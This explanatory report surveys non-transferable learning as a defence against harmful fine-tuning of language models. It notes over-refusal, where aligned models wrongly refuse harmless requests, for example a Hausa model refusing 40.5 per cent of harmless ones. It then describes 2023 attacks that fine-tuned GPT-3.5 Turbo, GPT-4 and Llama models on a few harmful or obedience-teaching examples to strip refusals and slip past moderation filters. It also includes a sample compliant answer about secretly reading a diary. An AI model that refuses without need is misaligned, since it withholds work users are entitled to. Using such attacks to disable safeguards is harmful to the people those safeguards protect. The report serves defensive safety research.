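# Non-transferable learning as a defence against harmful fine-tuning of language models

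## Safety alignment, fine-tuning and transfer between domains

Non-transferable learning (NTL) trains a neural network to perform well on one set of data and badly on another. Researchers devised it in 2021 to stop image classifiers from working on data that the classifiers' owners had not authorised. It has since attracted interest as a way to protect large language models from harmful fine-tuning, which is any further training that weakens a model's refusals of harmful requests, whether or not the person who supplied the data intended it.

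### Predicting tokens and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes generating text by picking the most likely token, appending it to the text and repeating the prediction. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example "The quick brown fox". If the probability were spread evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, "jumps" would have a 1 in 32,000 chance of coming next; training should make it the most likely token. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which quickly becomes tiny, so practitioners add their logarithms instead.

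Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on pairs, each made of a request $x$ and a desired response $y$. It minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), $D$ for the dataset, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th token of the response after the request and the earlier tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its loss on that response is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. Lower the first probability to 0.01 and the loss rises to about 4.93. Each training step takes a batch of examples, computes the direction in which every parameter would have to move to reduce the loss, and moves it that way by an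 amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate.

The fine-tuning formula is the same whatever the response is about. Experiments from 2023 onwards found that the procedure used to train a model to refuse can also train it to stop refusing.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, which takes a lot of memory and computation for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs less of both. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA keeps $W_0$ frozen and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is small. The layer then computes $W_0x + BAx$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4 per cent of that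 number. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the share of trainable parameters to as little as 0.01 per cent.

An attacker with modest hardware loses little quality by using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the two methods on nine models and four commercial datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. Full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA in all 72 paired comparisons, but LoRA recovered a median 98 per cent of the improvement while training between 3.1 and 12.6 per cent of the parameters. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that LoRA fell short by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. O'Neill and colleagues also found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning,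 so anyone who tests a defence against both methods at the same rate is probably using at least one badly tuned attack.

### How developers train refusals in

Instruction tuning is the stage of training in which developers fine-tune a model to follow requests. Safety alignment is the part of this stage that makes the model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares models at successive stages of training and finds that base models, which have only learned to predict text from a large general collection, almost never refuse, and that instruction-tuned models refuse reliably.

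The simplest form of safety alignment uses the loss above on a dataset that mixes ordinary requests, paired with helpful answers, and harmful requests, paired with refusals. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, making about 5 per cent of the dataset refusals is often enough to produce safe responses to about 95 per cent of harmful prompts.

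Many developers follow supervised fine-tuning with a second stage that trains the model on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports the effect of each stage on a model trained to refuse in Hausa. After supervised fine-tuning on the paper's smaller dataset, the model wrongly refused 40.5 per cent of harmless requests. DPO reduced this to 11 per cent and kept refusals of harmful requests at 100 per cent, but the Hausa in the refusals became much worse.

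Wrongful refusals of this kind are a common side effect. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace them to wording in the training data, some of it harmless, that a model learns to associate with refusing. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, find that training on stock refusal sentences makes models more likely to confuse questions such as "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?", whereas training only on the reasons for refusing reduces the confusion. Refusals may therefore rest partly on surface cues rather than on reliable recognition of harm.

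### Alignment data and harmful data

Suppose someone asks a model how to read a flatmate's diary without her finding out. In alignment data, the desired answer might be "I can't help with that. Her diary is private." In harmful data, the request is identical, but the desired answer might begin "Wait until she has left for work, and note exactly how the diary is lying."

Alignment data are the examples that developers use for safety alignment, mainly harmful requests paired with refusals, often mixed with harmless requests and helpful answers. Harmful data pair harmful requests with answers that comply. Training on one kind of answer makes the other less likely, because the probabilities of all possible first tokens sum to one. Making an opening such as "Wait" more likely therefore takes probability from other openings, and in an aligned model most of that probability is on the refusal. A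 model's harmful loss is its average prediction error on harmful data, so a lower loss means the model reproduces complying answers more closely.

Defenders also need harmful data. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists three uses for it: simulating attacks, testing the attacked model and, in some methods, training the defence. The samples for each purpose have to differ, because test results are very weak evidence that a defence works if it was trained on the attacker's examples.

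### Who controls the training

In a fine-tuning service, the customer chooses the data, and the provider trains its own model on it and controls the rest of the process. The provider can filter the data, set the algorithm and learning rate, and repair the model before serving it. It could also repeat the whole safety alignment after every job, but Huang and colleagues say providers usually do not, because each request would need additional computation and the extra training may reduce the model's performance on the customer's task. Some customers upload harmful data unintentionally because they never inspect what they have collected.

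The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can train it further without supervision. Someone who steals a closed model's parameters can do the same. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune away the refusals after release, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. Any protection against fine-tuning must therefore be in an open-weight model's parameters when it is released. Before publishing the models, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one for biological, chemical and cyber misuse and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high capability in those areas.

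OpenAI has recently cut back its fine-tuning service. Its *Deprecations* page records that it notified developers on 7 May 2026 of changes to self-serve fine-tuning, and its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide now describes the platform as winding down and closed to new users. In a thread on its developer forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer quotes an email that allows existing customers to start training jobs until 6 January 2027.

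### Source domain, target domain and transfer

In machine learning, a "domain" is a body of data with its own distinctive characteristics. A program trained to sort scanned handwritten digits into the classes 0 to 9 can also read some digits correctly in photographs of house numbers, even though the colours and typefaces differ and it never trained on such photographs. This is called transfer. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) measured it across pairs of digit collections in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a survey with its own benchmark. An ordinary classifier averaged 97.7 per cent accuracy on the collection it had trained on and 56.0 per cent on the other, where guessing would give about 10 per cent.

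Non-transferable learning (NTL) trains a model to perform well on data from one domain, the source, and badly on data from another, the target. Most research on transfer, by contrast, tries to improve performance on the target domain.

Hong and colleagues proposed using existing non-transferable learning methods to defend against harmful fine-tuning, with alignment data as the source domain and harmful data as the target domain. A language model trained this way would still refuse harmful requests but predict compliant answers poorly, and the hope is that later training on harmful data would have little effect. Their own experiments covered only image classifiers.

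Defending a language model differs from the digit example in two important ways. First, two digit collections share labels but contain different images, so a network can learn to tell the domains apart from the input. Alignment data and harmful data can have exactly the same input and differ only in the answer. Second, someone who runs an NTL classifier on house numbers only uses the model and gets poor results, whereas an attacker who fine-tunes a language model keeps training it until the results improve. Non-fine-tunable learning is meant to address this by keeping target performance low even after someone fine-tunes the model on target data.

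### The immunisation conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., February 2024) sets a standard for judging claims that a model resists fine-tuning. It assumes that the attacker has a limited attack budget, meaning the data, training steps and tuning effort available for harmful fine-tuning. Its four immunisation conditions are resistance, stability, generalisation and trainability.

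Resistance concerns how long the model holds out. Let $M^*_{\theta[t]}$ be the defended model after $t$ steps of training on harmful data $D_{\text{harmful}}$, let $f$ measure its harmfulness, and let $\phi$ be the highest harmfulness that the defender will accept. The number of steps needed to pass the threshold is then

$$t_\phi = \min\{\,t : f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) > \phi\,\}$$

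Strong resistance means that the model never passes the threshold, however long the attacker trains. Weak resistance means that the model passes it only at a step $t_\phi$ beyond the attacker's compute budget. If an undefended model passes the threshold after 50 steps and a defended one after 5,000, the attack takes a hundred times as many steps. That may stop a hobbyist but will do little to hinder a well-funded group.

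The figure is meaningful only for the strongest attack available, because changing the learning rate or batch size changes the count. Rosati and colleagues therefore ask researchers to use large datasets, to test learning rates ranging from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin it, and to include adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of the defence. They suggest setting the threshold $\phi$ to the harmfulness of the original safety-aligned model before any attack. A laxer threshold would require only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. They accept this as an early research goal but doubt that it should be called a defence.

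Stability requires the defended model to do about as well as the original on harmless tasks before anyone fine-tunes it: $g(M^*_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}})$, where $g$ measures capability on a reference dataset. Generalisation requires resistance to harmful examples that the defender did not have. These may come from the same kind of harm, such as new samples of toxic text, or, in the harder case, from a different kind, as when a model defended with toxic text is attacked with harmful questions and answers. Trainability requires the defended model to learn a harmless task in about as many steps as the original would need. Rosati and colleagues treat this condition as optional, since a model that nobody can train is still protected, but they note that without it, people with harmless purposes would have a strong motive to undo the defence.

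Terminology varies across the field. Huang and colleagues name only resistance and stability as goals for a fine-tuning service, and by stability they mean performance on the customer's task after fine-tuning, which is much closer to trainability in the original scheme. The original scheme covers supervised fine-tuning and leaves the defender to decide what counts as harm. It excludes attacks that use preference methods such as DPO or edit the parameters directly, as well as attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch.

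### Measuring harm and capability

To apply the conditions, researchers need measures for $f$ and $g$. To measure harmfulness, they give the fine-tuned model harmful requests and grade its answers. Huang and colleagues describe three ways of grading. Some teams use a moderation model, a classifier that flags harmful text, and report the percentage of flagged answers as the harmful score. Others have GPT-4 rate each answer on a five-point scale, or search the answers for fixed strings. Many papers report an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests for which the grader judges the attack successful. A percentage from a moderation model can't be converted into an average GPT-4 grade, or vice versa, so comparisons between papers are risky. If a string search looks only for stock refusals such as "I cannot", it counts gibberish as a successful attack.

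Capability benchmarks are standard sets of questions with known answers. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems with numerical answers. If the defended model scores lower on MMLU than the original, that is evidence against stability. To test trainability, researchers fine-tune the defended model on a harmless task and measure its accuracy on that task, which Huang and colleagues call fine-tune accuracy. Rosati and colleagues recommend tasks on which models start out poorly, such as turning text into structured data, because high accuracy after training does not show that a model can still learn if it already did well before.

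Neither kind of measure is enough on its own. A model would get a perfect harmfulness score if it refused every request or was too damaged to write a sentence. The Hausa model refused every harmful request, but it also refused two in five harmless ones.

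## Non-transferable learning in image and text classifiers, 2021 to 2024

A company that pays to train a classifier may want evidence that a copy found elsewhere is its own, and may want to stop customers from using the classifier on data outside their licence. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) proposed a single training method for both purposes in *Non-Transferable Learning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022. Earlier researchers had proved ownership with watermarks, for example by training a network to misclassify images that carry a secret mark, but fine-tuning could often erase these watermarks. Others had encrypted a network's parameters with a key, which limits who can use the model but not what data they use it on. Wang and colleagues wanted to restrict the data too, and give the example of a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants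 to prevent its use by teenagers.

### The objective and why it needs a bound

In their 2025 survey, Hong and colleagues write the general objective of NTL as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_s}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{src}}(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{tgt}}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network, $D_s$ the source domain, $D_t$ the target domain, and $\lambda$ the weight on the target domain. The minus sign means that the objective falls whenever the target loss rises.

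In this form the objective has no lowest value. A classifier's loss on an example, like a language model's loss on a token, is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct class, and this loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. With $\lambda = 1$, a training step that raises the target loss from 10 to 20 and the source loss from 0.1 to 9 lowers the objective from −9.9 to −11, which counts as an improvement. But the network is now useless on the source, since assigning equal probability to ten classes would give a loss of only 2.3.

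Wang and colleagues avoid this with a cap on the target term:

$$L^*_{\text{ntl}} = L_S - \min(\beta,\; \alpha L_A)$$

$L_S$ is the source loss, and $L_A$ is the loss on an "auxiliary" domain, which is the target domain itself if the trainer has data from it. They set $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, so once $L_A$ reaches 10, the second term stays constant and further training only reduces the source loss.

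The cap leaves another weakness. An image classifier has a feature extractor $\Phi$, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a smaller classifier $\Omega$ on top, which turns the features into a class. Training might change only $\Omega$ and leave the features of the two domains much alike. Anyone with a few labelled target images could then restore target performance by fine-tuning $\Omega$. The full objective therefore also rewards distance between the features:

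$$L_{\text{ntl}} = L_S - \min(\beta,\; \alpha\, L_A\, L_{\text{dis}}), \qquad L_{\text{dis}} = \min\big(\beta',\; \alpha' \cdot \text{MMD}(\Phi(x_s), \Phi(x_t))\big)$$

with $\alpha' = 0.1$ and $\beta' = 1$. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets of points are as distributions. Because the formula multiplies $L_A$ by $L_{\text{dis}}$, a high target loss counts for nothing while the features of the two domains coincide.

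### Maximum mean discrepancy by hand

MMD uses a kernel, a function that gives two points a similarity between 0 and 1. With the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y) = e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, identical points have similarity 1, points one unit apart have 0.607, and points three units apart have 0.011. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the source, plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity between them.

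Suppose the extractor produces a single feature, with values 0 and 1 for two source images and the same values for two target images. Within each set, the four ordered pairs have similarities 1, 1, 0.607 and 0.607, which average 0.803. The four pairs between the sets have the same average, so the squared MMD is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.803 = 0.

If the target features move to {3, 4}, the averages within the sets are still 0.803, but the four similarities between the sets fall to 0.011, 0.0003, 0.135 and 0.011, which average 0.039. The squared MMD is then 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.039, or about 1.53.

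A classifier could read this feature and answer "cat" below 0.5 and "dog" above it. With both domains at {0, 1}, the rule it learned on the source also works on the target. After the target moves to {3, 4}, the classifier labels every target image "dog", and its accuracy on an even mixture of cats and dogs drops to 50 per cent. Distance alone does not guarantee mistakes, however. If the target cat moved to −3 and the target dog to 4, the squared MMD would be about 1.29 and the classifier would get both right. The target loss in the objective penalises that solution.

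MMD also levels off. Moving the target features from {3, 4} to {103, 104} would add only about 0.08. The squared MMD for one Gaussian kernel cannot exceed 2. Wang and colleagues use a kernel without the division by 2 and combine five widths of it. Even the sum of five such terms cannot exceed 10, so after multiplication by $\alpha' = 0.1$ the cap $\beta' = 1$ never takes effect. At the published settings, only the cap on the product limits the objective.

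Their theoretical case for the method concerns mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For features $z$, input $x$, label $y$ and domain $n$, they prove that

$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(z;y\mid n)$$

Research on transfer usually tries to make $I(z;n)$ small, so that features carry no information about the domain, whereas NTL tries to make it large. The NTL paper argues that a higher target loss reduces $I(z;y\mid n)$ and so raises the upper limit on $I(z;n)$. A higher limit does not guarantee a higher $I(z;n)$, which is another reason for the MMD term. The paper argues that increasing MMD does raise $I(z;n)$ if the domains have equal numbers of samples, spread symmetrically around their centres. It also reports that estimates of $I(z;n)$ increased during training on handwritten digits.

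### Results on images

Wang and colleagues tested NTL on five digit datasets: MNIST (handwritten), USPS (scanned from envelopes), SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on varied backgrounds) and SYN-D (synthetic digits on noisy backgrounds). They also used CIFAR10 and STL10, which contain everyday objects and animals, and VisDA, which has 12 classes. They started each network from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large image dataset, and then trained it on 8,000 source images.

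The table gives some of their digit results as percentage accuracy. Random guessing would score about 10 per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | NTL with target data | NTL with source data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 98.9 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| MNIST | USPS | 86.4 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 33.3 | 13.1 | 20.8 |
| MNIST-M | MNIST-M | 91.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| MNIST-M | MNIST | 97.0 | 11.7 | 14.7 |
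| SYN-D | SYN-D | 97.2 | 96.1 | 96.9 |
| SYN-D | MNIST | 60.4 | 10.7 | 39.2 |

When the trainer had target data, target accuracy on the digits fell by about 80 per cent of its original value, while source accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.3 per cent. The scaling factors had little effect on the results. With $\alpha$ set from 0.01 to 0.5, a network trained on MNIST scored between 14.2 and 14.5 per cent on USPS.

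To prove ownership, the owner makes a target domain by adding a faint pattern to copies of the source images. The pattern is a little extra red in every pixel with an even row or column number. An ordinary CIFAR10 classifier scored 89.2 per cent on clean images and 81.7 per cent on marked ones, whereas the NTL classifier scored 88.9 per cent and 14.8 per cent. A drop as large as the NTL classifier's is evidence that a model came from the owner.

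Wang and colleagues then tried six methods for removing watermarks. Four fine-tuned the network for 200 passes over 30 per cent of the training set. Of the other two, one wrote a new watermark over the old one and the other deleted 70 per cent of the parameters. Accuracy on marked CIFAR10 images stayed between 12.9 and 15.0 per cent with all six methods. One method reset the classifier $\Omega$ to random weights before fine-tuning and still failed, which suggests that the restriction extended into the feature extractor.

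To restrict a model to authorised data, the owner reverses the roles and makes the marked images the source domain. One such model scored 98.5 per cent on marked MNIST digits and 11.6 per cent on unmarked ones. The highest accuracy on unauthorised digits was 42.7 per cent, when a model authorised for marked MNIST-M received marked MNIST. The mark itself offers little security, because Wang and colleagues did not make it hard to forge and left that to later work.

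### When the target domain is unknown

*Target-specified* NTL requires data from the domain that the owner wants to block, but the owner often cannot know in advance which domain that will be. *Source-only* NTL uses only source data and tries to lower performance on every domain except the source.

Wang and colleagues generate substitute target data with a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes an image from random noise and a class label, and the discriminator predicts whether an image is real and which class it belongs to. Once the generator can imitate the source domain, they freeze the discriminator and train the generator to move its images away from the source, up to a set distance measured by MMD. They use five distance limits, from 0.1 to 0.5. A classification loss keeps each image recognisable as its class. To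 keep the generated sets from all moving in the same direction, they also freeze progressively larger parts of the generator, which gives four directions. The resulting images serve as the auxiliary domain in the ordinary NTL objective.

The generated images worked almost as well as real target data in many cases, but the model trained on SYN-D still read 39.2 per cent of MNIST digits correctly. Evidently the generated images did not cover the kind of difference between those two datasets. Later methods use simpler substitutes. According to the 2025 survey by Hong and colleagues, one method blurs or sharpens source images or partly inverts their colours, which changes their appearance but not what they show.

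### Fitting a chosen wrong output

Maximising the loss penalises the correct answer without specifying what the network should answer instead. Several methods from 2023 onwards train the network to produce a chosen wrong output on target data. Training then minimises the loss and has a natural end point, because the loss reaches its floor when the network gives that output. Hong and colleagues call the older approach untargeted and the newer one targeted, and say that targeted methods always converge better.

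The choice of target output affects how easily someone can recover the correct labels. A 2023 method called DSO replaces each correct label with the next one, so the network learns to call a 3 a 4. The network can still tell the digits apart, and anyone who notices the pattern can subtract one to get the right answer. A variant of SOPHON, a 2024 method, trains the network towards equal probabilities for all classes, which leaves no such pattern in its answers.

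*Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces H-NTL, which chooses the output by separating what an image shows from how it looks. In the paper's example, a wildlife park trains a classifier on photographs of camels and sheep in the wild and wants it to fail at a zoo. Camels in the park's photographs usually stand in desert and sheep on grass, so NTL with statistical measures such as MMD may learn to recognise desert and grass instead of the animals. It may also learn that a camel's shape has nothing to do with the label "camel" when the camel is in a zoo. Both lessons are false, and they can fail when the backgrounds change slightly.

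H-NTL assumes that two hidden factors produce every image $X$. Content $C$ determines the label $Y$, and style $S$ determines the domain $D$:

$$X = f_x(S, C), \qquad D = f_d(S), \qquad Y = f_y(C)$$

The equations omit small noise terms. Content and style may still be correlated, as camels and deserts are.

To estimate the factors, Hong and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The network has one encoder for content and another for style. They train it to predict the label from the content numbers and the domain from the style numbers, and to reconstruct the image from both. Training also keeps both sets of numbers close to a standard bell-shaped distribution.

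The final classifier then learns to match the content encoder on source images and the style encoder on target images. At the zoo, it would respond to fences and paths instead of animals. In the ideal case, called optimal untransferability, the target features are statistically independent of both the labels and the source features. This depends on style being a poor predictor of the label in the target domain. If the zoo kept its camels on sand and its sheep on grass, the style features would reveal which animal was in the image.

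The 2025 survey by Hong and colleagues found mixed results for H-NTL. Across CIFAR10 and STL10, H-NTL had a source accuracy of 87.2 per cent, compared with 83.9 for the original method and 88.2 for ordinary training. Both NTL methods held target accuracy at 9.9 per cent. On Office-Home, a harder collection of household and office objects, H-NTL lowered target accuracy from 36.9 to 17.0 per cent but also lowered source accuracy from 66.4 to 51.1. On TerraInc, it lowered target accuracy only from 14.9 to 14.6 per cent.

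### Text classifiers and secret keys

*Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification* (Zeng and Lu, 2022) extended NTL to text. Its method, UNTL, needs target texts but not their labels. It adds a small classifier to BERT, a language model that turns a passage into features. The classifier decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The domains are five genres from the MultiNLI collection: articles from *Slate* magazine, telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction.

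The UNTL loss is

$$L_{\text{UNTL}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta L_{\text{DC}} - \lambda \min(c,\, d_{S,T})$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on labelled source texts, and $d_{S,T}$ is the MMD between source and target features, capped at $c$. $L_{\text{DC}}$ is the loss of an extra classifier that predicts which domain a text comes from. Minimising it clearly separates the features of the two domains. Only $L_{\text{CE}}$ requires task labels, so the target texts don't need them.

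With ordinary training, a classifier trained only on travel guides scored 80.4 per cent on government documents. With UNTL it scored 34.6 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected from random guessing. Across all pairs of genres, target accuracy fell to between 32.6 and 40.0 per cent, while source accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point on average. The original method, which uses target labels, did not do meaningfully better. Removing the MMD term raised average target accuracy from 35.3 to 43.1 per cent, so the domain classifier was not enough on its own.

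UNTL never trains the network to give wrong answers on the target. Zeng and Lu found that the network tends to give every target text the same label, which resembles the example in which the target features moved to {3, 4}. They acknowledge that accuracy would be high if nearly all target texts had that label. Low accuracy on a balanced test is therefore weaker evidence of protection than it looks. Their theoretical argument also relies on raising an upper limit on target error, which permits more mistakes but doesn't guarantee them.

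An owner may want to give some users access to the target domain without training another model. Zeng and Lu provide two kinds of secret key for this. The first is a sentence placed before the input. Their experiments use "Here this a password key messages, Do not tell others." During training, an additional loss term brings the features of target texts with this prefix close to the source features, while the features of target texts without the prefix stay far away. The second key is an adapter, a small network that alters the input's numerical representation before BERT processes it. The adapter adds 99,000 parameters to BERT's 109 million.

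The sentence raised average target accuracy from 36.0 to 69.7 per cent, and the adapter raised it from 36.1 to 74.4 per cent. The sentence also reduced accuracy on source texts by about 5 percentage points, but the adapter did not. A few words at the start of an input recovered most of the lost accuracy, so this version of UNTL restricts access to the network's ability to classify target texts but leaves that ability in the parameters.

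### Undoing the restriction with source data

In 2024, Hong, Shen and Liu showed in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* that an attacker with the model's parameters and 10 per cent of the source data, but no target-domain data, could restore much of the model's target accuracy. Their attack, TransNTL, worked against the original NTL and against CUTI-domain, a 2023 method that also maximises the loss on target images redrawn in the style of the source. The original tests had suggested that people with only source data could do little to weaken NTL's protection.

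The table shows target accuracy in per cent before and after the attack, next to that of a classifier with no restriction.

| Source and target | No restriction | NTL, before and after | CUTI-domain, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, other digits | 47.5 | 12.2, 37.6 | 8.7, 48.4 |
| CIFAR10, STL10 | 68.5 | 10.1, 49.7 | 9.9, 62.3 |
| STL10, CIFAR10 | 62.4 | 11.1, 60.3 | 10.2, 65.2 |
| VisDA training images, VisDA validation images | 34.0 | 5.5, 22.5 | 10.3, 31.2 |

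In these tests the attack reduced source accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points. It also worked against ownership marks. On VisDA, it raised CUTI-domain's accuracy on marked images from 17.6 to 89.3 per cent, close to its accuracy on clean images, which nearly eliminated the difference meant to identify the owner.

Plain fine-tuning on the same 10 per cent of data never raised target accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points in the pairs shown. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' earlier findings, but their attacks were too weak to support a general claim of robustness.

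The weakness comes from how NTL behaves on data that belong to neither domain. Hong and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits. An ordinary classifier still labelled 95.6 per cent of the noisy images correctly, compared with 66.1 per cent for the NTL model and 9.1 per cent for CUTI-domain. Both methods tended to assign noisy source images confidently to a single class, the same one they assigned to target images. The restriction thus applied to almost all data outside the source domain, not just to the target domain.

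They explain this by the shape of the loss. The NTL models had reached a sharp minimum on source data, where small parameter changes raise the loss steeply, and a much flatter minimum on target data. Flat minima tend to go with behaviour that carries over to new data, so the learned failure on target data generalised better than the learned accuracy on source data. This also explains why an attacker doesn't need target data. Slightly altered source images cause the same failure as target images, and correcting it on the altered images largely corrects it on target images too.

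The repair that Hong and colleagues propose is to remove this overlap before release. They add a term to the NTL objective that penalises any difference between the model's predictions on a source image and on altered versions of it:

$$L_{\text{RobustNTL}} = L_{\text{NTL}} + \lambda_{\text{df}} \max_{p \in P} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_s}\big[\text{KL}(f_\theta(p(x)), f_\theta(x))\big]$$

Here $P$ is a collection of alterations such as noise and blur, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The maximum corresponds to the alteration that changes the predictions most.

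The repair was tested on CUTI-domain, the more vulnerable method. With CIFAR10 as source and STL10 as target, the attack had no effect, and target accuracy stayed at 10.0 per cent. On VisDA, the attack still raised target accuracy from 7.0 to 23.6 per cent, a gain of 16.6 percentage points, compared with 20.9 without the repair. Both tests used the attack that the repair was designed to stop, so they provide little evidence about other attacks.

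In tests for Hong and colleagues' 2025 survey, TransNTL raised the target accuracy of all five methods it was run against, and took H-NTL from 9.9 to 63.7 per cent. In harmful fine-tuning of a language model, the attacker fine-tunes the model on labelled target data. Hong and colleagues point out that most NTL papers, including those on the original method, UNTL and H-NTL, had not tested this kind of attack.

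## How fine-tuning was found to weaken refusals, from 2023

In October and November 2023, four research teams reported that fine-tuning had removed most refusals from safety-aligned language models. The attacks needed little data or money, and the models kept nearly all their general ability.

### Attacks with harmful data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with complying answers. They then tested each model on 330 different requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of its answers with the worst grade from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. OpenAI's checks on uploaded data did not flag the attacks.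 Fine-tuning Llama on ten examples took five training steps.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked eight open-weight models from five organisations by fine-tuning them on 100 examples. Their 200 test questions concerned illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three subjects they had kept out of the training data. The models answered between 0 and 25.5 per cent of the questions before the attack and between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent after it. Training in English also weakened refusals in other languages. After the attack, Llama-2-13B-Chat answered 98.5 per cent of the questions in Chinese and 92.5 per cent in French, up from about 19 per cent in each.

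Larger models were no more resistant to fine-tuning. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the model on a single GPU for less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned version refused 5. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, on 340 examples at an estimated cost of under $245.

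The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered. The figures from Qi and colleagues count only the answers with the worst grade.

| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 1.8 | 88.8 |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 1.8 | 91.8 |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
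| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 50 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | dataset withheld | 5.0 | 99.4 |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | 6.8 | 94.9 |

The teams used different requests and graders, so the rows do not show which model was easiest to attack. The GPT-4 test used only 59 prompts, drawn from the same two collections as the training prompts.

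The models' capability scores barely changed, so the attacks had not merely broken them. Llama-2-13B-Chat averaged 55.8 over six benchmarks before the attack by Yang and colleagues and 55.1 after it. On MMLU, GPT-4 went from 82.0 to 81.3 per cent and Llama 2-Chat 70B from 62 to 63 per cent.

After Zhan and colleagues told OpenAI about their results, the company began to filter some harmful prompts out of fine-tuning jobs, but the researchers' training examples still passed the filter. Lermen and colleagues knew of no technique that provably removed unsafe capabilities without compromising the model. They listed non-transferable learning among the ideas that might lead to more robust models.

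### Data with nothing harmful in it

Qi and colleagues also wrote ten training examples that contained no harmful content but taught a model to describe itself as wholly obedient and to begin its answers by agreeing. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers graded most harmful to 87.3 per cent of harmful requests, and Llama-2-7b-Chat did so for as many as 72.1 per cent. None of the moderation tools the team tried flagged any of the examples.

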